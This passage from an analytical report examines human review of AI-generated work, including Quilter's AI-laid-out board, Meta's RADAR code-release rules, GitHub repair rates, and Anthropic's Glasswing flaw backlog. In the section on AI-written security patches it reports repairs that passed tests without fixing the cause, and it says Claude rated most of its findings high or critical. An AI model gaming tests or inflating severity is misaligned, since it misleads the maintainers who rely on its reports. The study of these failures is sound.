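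The unfinished routing also shows that a layout can pass a design-rule check and still be incomplete. The company describes both layouts as free of design-rule violations, yet 1.6% of the baseboard's routing was unfinished. If that percentage counts pins, about 32 of the board's roughly 2,000 pins still lacked connections, and somebody had to add them before the computer could work.

Quilter's *Cleaning Up an AI-Designed Computer* (2025) describes a specification gap that took engineers much of their time. Signals to a memory chip have to arrive together, so the system matched the lengths of the wires. But it ignored the delay added by each via, a small metal connection between layers. Once the engineers counted the vias, the wires missed their targets and had to be retuned by hand. The engineers also enlarged the copper areas that carry power and moved a coil beside its power converter,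 which meant shifting several neighbouring parts.

The headline comparison is between 38.5 hours of expert work and a quoted 428 hours, an 11-fold reduction. Quilter's *Download Project Speedrun Design Files* calls the 38.5 hours "end-to-end", but the detailed account attributes all of them to cleanup, so the figure excludes preparation. This omission is partly fair, because a manual layout would have needed much of the same preparation. Comparing the 26.5 hours spent on the module with a quote for a manual layout is less fair, because the engineers had reused NXP's placement. A quote is also only an estimate.

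The figures also leave out the time spent improving the system. Early runs on the module completed only 60% to 70% of the routing, and most of the paired wires for fast signals failed. The company changed its software and reran the module night after night until the result was good enough. A customer with a similar board might benefit from those improvements, but a customer with a very different board might have to wait for further changes to the software.

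Quilter's *Validating an AI-Designed Computer* (2025) reports that the boards powered on at the first attempt, ran their memory at full speed and started Linux. They then handled a camera, a display and a network connection together without crashing, and several copies behaved alike. This is good evidence that the layout was basically sound, since memory rarely works at that speed when the wires are badly routed. The company had not yet tested long-term reliability, behaviour over a full range of temperatures, or electromagnetic interference, which can disturb nearby radios even when a board runs correctly.

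There is little independent evidence. VentureBeat also reports that the computer started on the first attempt, but it relies on the company's figures. Quilter has at least published the files from before and after the engineers' cleanup, so an outside board designer could count the changes. A stronger test would be to give the same new circuit to the system and to several human designers, record everyone's hours from the start, and run the same interference and heat tests on all the boards.

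### Code that Meta releases without a human reviewer

Meta runs the largest divided review described here. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) explain why the company built it in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*. In one year, the number of lines in a typical human-submitted change rose by 105.9%, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. Together, these increases roughly tripled the amount of code to review per developer. AI agents produced most of the growth in the number of changes.

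The system, RADAR, can release a change to the company's code without human review. Many AI-written changes come from runbooks, which are saved instructions for one kind of job, such as removing unused code. These changes must pass every test in the table.

| What the system examines | Condition for release |
|---|---|
| The runbook's record | In the past 60 days, no serious incidents, few reversals, few rejections by people, and enough released changes to judge |
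| The code it touches | No open-source code, code subject to financial-reporting law, or code that needs extra reviews |
| Predicted risk | Among the safest 50% of changes for trusted runbooks, or the safest 20% for others |
| The change itself | A language model finds only safe kinds of change, with confidence of at least 8 out of 10 |
| Volume | Within the runbook's daily limit, which can be as high as 2,000 |

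An approved change then waits for a set time, during which a person can still reject it. Parts of the company can set their own thresholds, and one effectively skips the risk score for automated changes. Human-written changes have a stricter risk limit, which normally allows only the safest 5%, and some are released before a person reviews them.

This rule combines most of the methods from earlier sections. The runbook's record resembles the track record that aviation regulators use, and the list of excluded code reflects a judgement about consequences. A confidence of 8 out of 10 is weak evidence by itself, because language models judge their own reliability poorly, but it is only one of several conditions.

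RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and released 331,720 of them, or 62%. Many changes at Meta never enter the system, so 62% isn't the automation rate for all of Meta's code. The changes that RADAR reviewed had a third of the reversal rate of other changes and one-fiftieth of the rate of serious incidents.

These figures are impressive, but they don't show that RADAR reviews code better than people do, because it is supposed to pick changes that would rarely cause trouble whoever reviewed them. Adams and colleagues illustrate the risk score with a setting that flags the riskiest 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. In that example, a flagged change is 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, so sorting changes by risk can by itself produce a very large difference in incident rates. The reported rates also cover every change that RADAR reviewed,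 including those it passed to people.

According to a footnote, experts examined every incident and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them, although the wording is unclear. If they were right, reviewing these changes by hand would have taken a lot of time and prevented none of the incidents. But it is hard to judge afterwards what a reviewer would have noticed. Meta could find out by having people also review a random sample of the changes that qualify for release. RADAR has reviewed as many as 25,000 changes in a day, so Meta could run this test more easily than most organisations.

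The time savings are a little unclear too. Adams and colleagues report that the median time to finish a change fell by "over 330%", but a time can't fall by more than 100%. They may mean that human-reviewed changes took more than three or four times as long. Review time was 35% lower.

### Later fixes to AI-written code

The results from public software projects are less favorable. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed changes that projects on the code-sharing site GitHub accepted in the first half of 2025. They looked for later changes that repaired the original one within 30 days, and used people and a language model to check the matches.

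| | Accepted changes | Later repaired |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 2,012 | 74 (3.68%) |
| Human-written | 4,063 | 95 (2.34%) |

That is about 13 more repairs per 1,000 changes. Within the same projects, the odds of a repair were 1.62 times as high for AI-written changes, though the true ratio could plausibly be from 1.1 to 2.4. Agents have improved a lot since then, so today's difference may be smaller. The repair counts also leave out faults that nobody repaired within the month.

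These results don't contradict Meta's, because Meta released selected changes of familiar kinds, while the GitHub projects accepted whatever changes their developers chose. The GitHub comparison doesn't separate changes that a person reviewed from unreviewed ones, so it can't show how much human review would have helped.

Most signals visible when a project accepted a change did little to predict whether the change would later need a repair. Within a single project, though, the number of rounds of edits was useful. A change that had taken ten times as many rounds as another had 6.1 times the odds of needing a repair. This is some evidence for looking more closely at designs that pass an automatic check only after many attempts.

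It is hard to establish how much AI-written code people review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared changes within the same projects and reported that about 30% of the AI-written ones and 31% of the human-written ones had a recorded human review. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that the share of accepted AI-written changes without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the share for human-written changes.

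The studies use different samples and can also differ in whom they count as a reviewer. In the data that Agarwal and colleagues analysed, 40.1% of the AI-written changes were examined by no human except the developer who had asked the agent for them. If that developer counts as an independent reviewer, AI-written code gets more independent review than human-written code; if the developer counts as the author, it gets less. A design office should decide who counts as an independent reviewer before it reports an automation rate. An architect who prompts an AI system for a house plan and then approves it has reviewed the plan, but not independently.

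### When programs find faults faster than people can fix them

A check is useful only if somebody can deal with what it finds. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses its strongest models to look for security flaws in important software. The volunteers and staff who maintain that software must then confirm and fix each flaw. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports the security firm VulnCheck's analysis of Anthropic's public records as of 2 November.

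| | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| Duplicates or withdrawn | 2,073 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |

The last four rows add up to the 7,349 in the ledger. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data of its own, is too harsh when it calls the result a staggering failure in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis of the same records, points out that Anthropic counts 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a repair, and that the 217 are only those with the status "fixed". Many reports were also new, as more than 60% of the ledger's entries had appeared since early September.

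Even so, 629 repairs are only 12% of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. At about 90 a month, repairing the other 4,458 would take more than four years, even if no new reports arrived. In the eight weeks before 2 November, Anthropic found another 11,813 possible flaws.

Human review is also the bottleneck at an earlier stage, before flaws are reported to maintainers. Anthropic says in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it had found over 29,000 possible flaws by October but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. It now also sends unreviewed reports to maintainers who ask for them, which shifts the sorting to people who may have even less time.

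The number of false alarms depends greatly on whether somebody checks the reports first. Outside security firms examined 6,376 of the findings and judged 94.2% of them valid, although KIberblick notes that this count includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports. VulnCheck reports that of the 34 published so far, he had settled 25, confirming six as minor vulnerabilities and rejecting 19. One project can't establish a general rate, but that experience gives a maintainer good reason to read the next report less carefully.

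A team that can't fix every flaw should start with those that could do the most harm, so it needs useful severity ratings. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. When nine in ten findings are rated high or critical, the ratings hardly help a team decide what to fix first. A plan checker would have the same problem if a program marked a missing north arrow and a missing fire exit as equally serious.

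AI could also write the repairs, but those need review too. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repair six complicated security flaws under varying conditions. The models rarely closed every known way to exploit a flaw without changing how the program behaved. Some repairs passed the tests without fixing the underlying cause, much as an AI system might delete a handrail to pass a width check. The flaws were deliberately hard and newer models probably do better, but the study is a good reason not to clear the backlog by accepting every repair that passes its tests.

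### Unexplained diagrams in regulated industries

In fields such as aerospace, cars and medical devices, engineers have to show a regulator how a design meets its requirements. *Explainability as a Compliance Requirement* (Shah, Hussein and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with ten practitioners who had used AI tools to turn written requirements into design diagrams, such as diagrams of how the parts of a system exchange messages. Seven of the ten still used the tools.

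The tools produced in minutes drafts that had once taken days or weeks. But nine of the ten practitioners complained that the tools did not explain their output, and people in every field reported extensive manual checking. One engineer found that a diagram left out interactions between a car's brakes and its central controller. Another said the tool had dropped a requirement for the system to pause, without giving a reason. Some teams spent weeks checking diagrams, which reduced the savings they had expected.

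Interviews with ten volunteers recruited through LinkedIn can't show how common the problem is, and they didn't measure the hours involved. The tools are also at least a year old. But the complaint about omissions should still apply to newer tools, because omissions are hard to spot in any tidy diagram.

The practitioners asked for tools that trace each part of a diagram to its source. If the tools also traced each requirement to the parts of the diagram that refer to it, a program could find omissions by listing the requirements with no links, including the requirement to pause. An engineer would still have to judge whether the linked parts are right, since a link to the braking requirement doesn't prove that the brakes will work.

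### Why the same review suits some fields better than others

Chip, circuit-board and software design differ in how much of the requirement is formally specified, how soon a fault becomes apparent, and how easily people can undo it. The table gives broad judgements, and each field has exceptions.

| Field | How much is formal | When a fault shows itself | Cost of undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | All the layout rules, but only part of what the chip should do | Often when engineers test the first chips, months after the design is finished | Up to tens of millions of dollars for a new version |
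| Circuit boards | Most spacing and connection rules, less of the behaviour | Often at power-on, but sometimes only after long use | About a week and a modest sum for a simple prototype |
| Online services | Whatever the tests and proofs cover | Often within days | Often minutes, unless data has leaked or disappeared |
| Cars, aircraft and medical devices | Part, with written evidence for the rest | In testing or after years of use | A redesign, new approval or a recall |
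| Buildings | Just under half of the requirements in the healthcare documents | Sometimes only in a fire or an earthquake | Usually very high once people have built it |

Meta can release code without a complete formal specification because it can release a change gradually, watch for trouble and quickly restore the old version. Chip companies have better formal rules but can't undo a mistake cheaply, so they have to find it before manufacture. Building designers have neither the formal rules of chip companies nor Meta's ability to release changes gradually and reverse them, so Meta's low incident rate is poor evidence for releasing house plans without human review, even if a program could read the plans perfectly.

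Suppose a review costs $200 and catches 80% of faults. If a faulty software change costs $1,000 to find and reverse, then under the earlier cost rule, review is worthwhile only when the chance of a fault is above 25%. If a faulty chip costs $20 million, the threshold is 0.00125%. As with the balconies, a chip company therefore has to review anything that its checks don't cover.

The consequences of errors also vary within each field. A security flaw may do no visible harm until an attacker finds it, and nobody can recall stolen data, so an error in code that handles passwords is more like an error in an escape stair than one in a web page button. Meta's exclusions reflect this for some kinds of code. Mistakes in a garden shed are likewise cheap to correct, so a city could release plans for sheds long before it considered releasing plans for apartment blocks.

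People can also find faults sooner. Quilter's engineers powered up a prototype before anyone depended on it. Similarly, an architect can walk through a model of a house on a screen, checking whether a wardrobe will fit up the stairs and whether any beam is too low. If an AI system can revise the plan in minutes, correcting the faults the architect finds costs very little until the builders pour the concrete.
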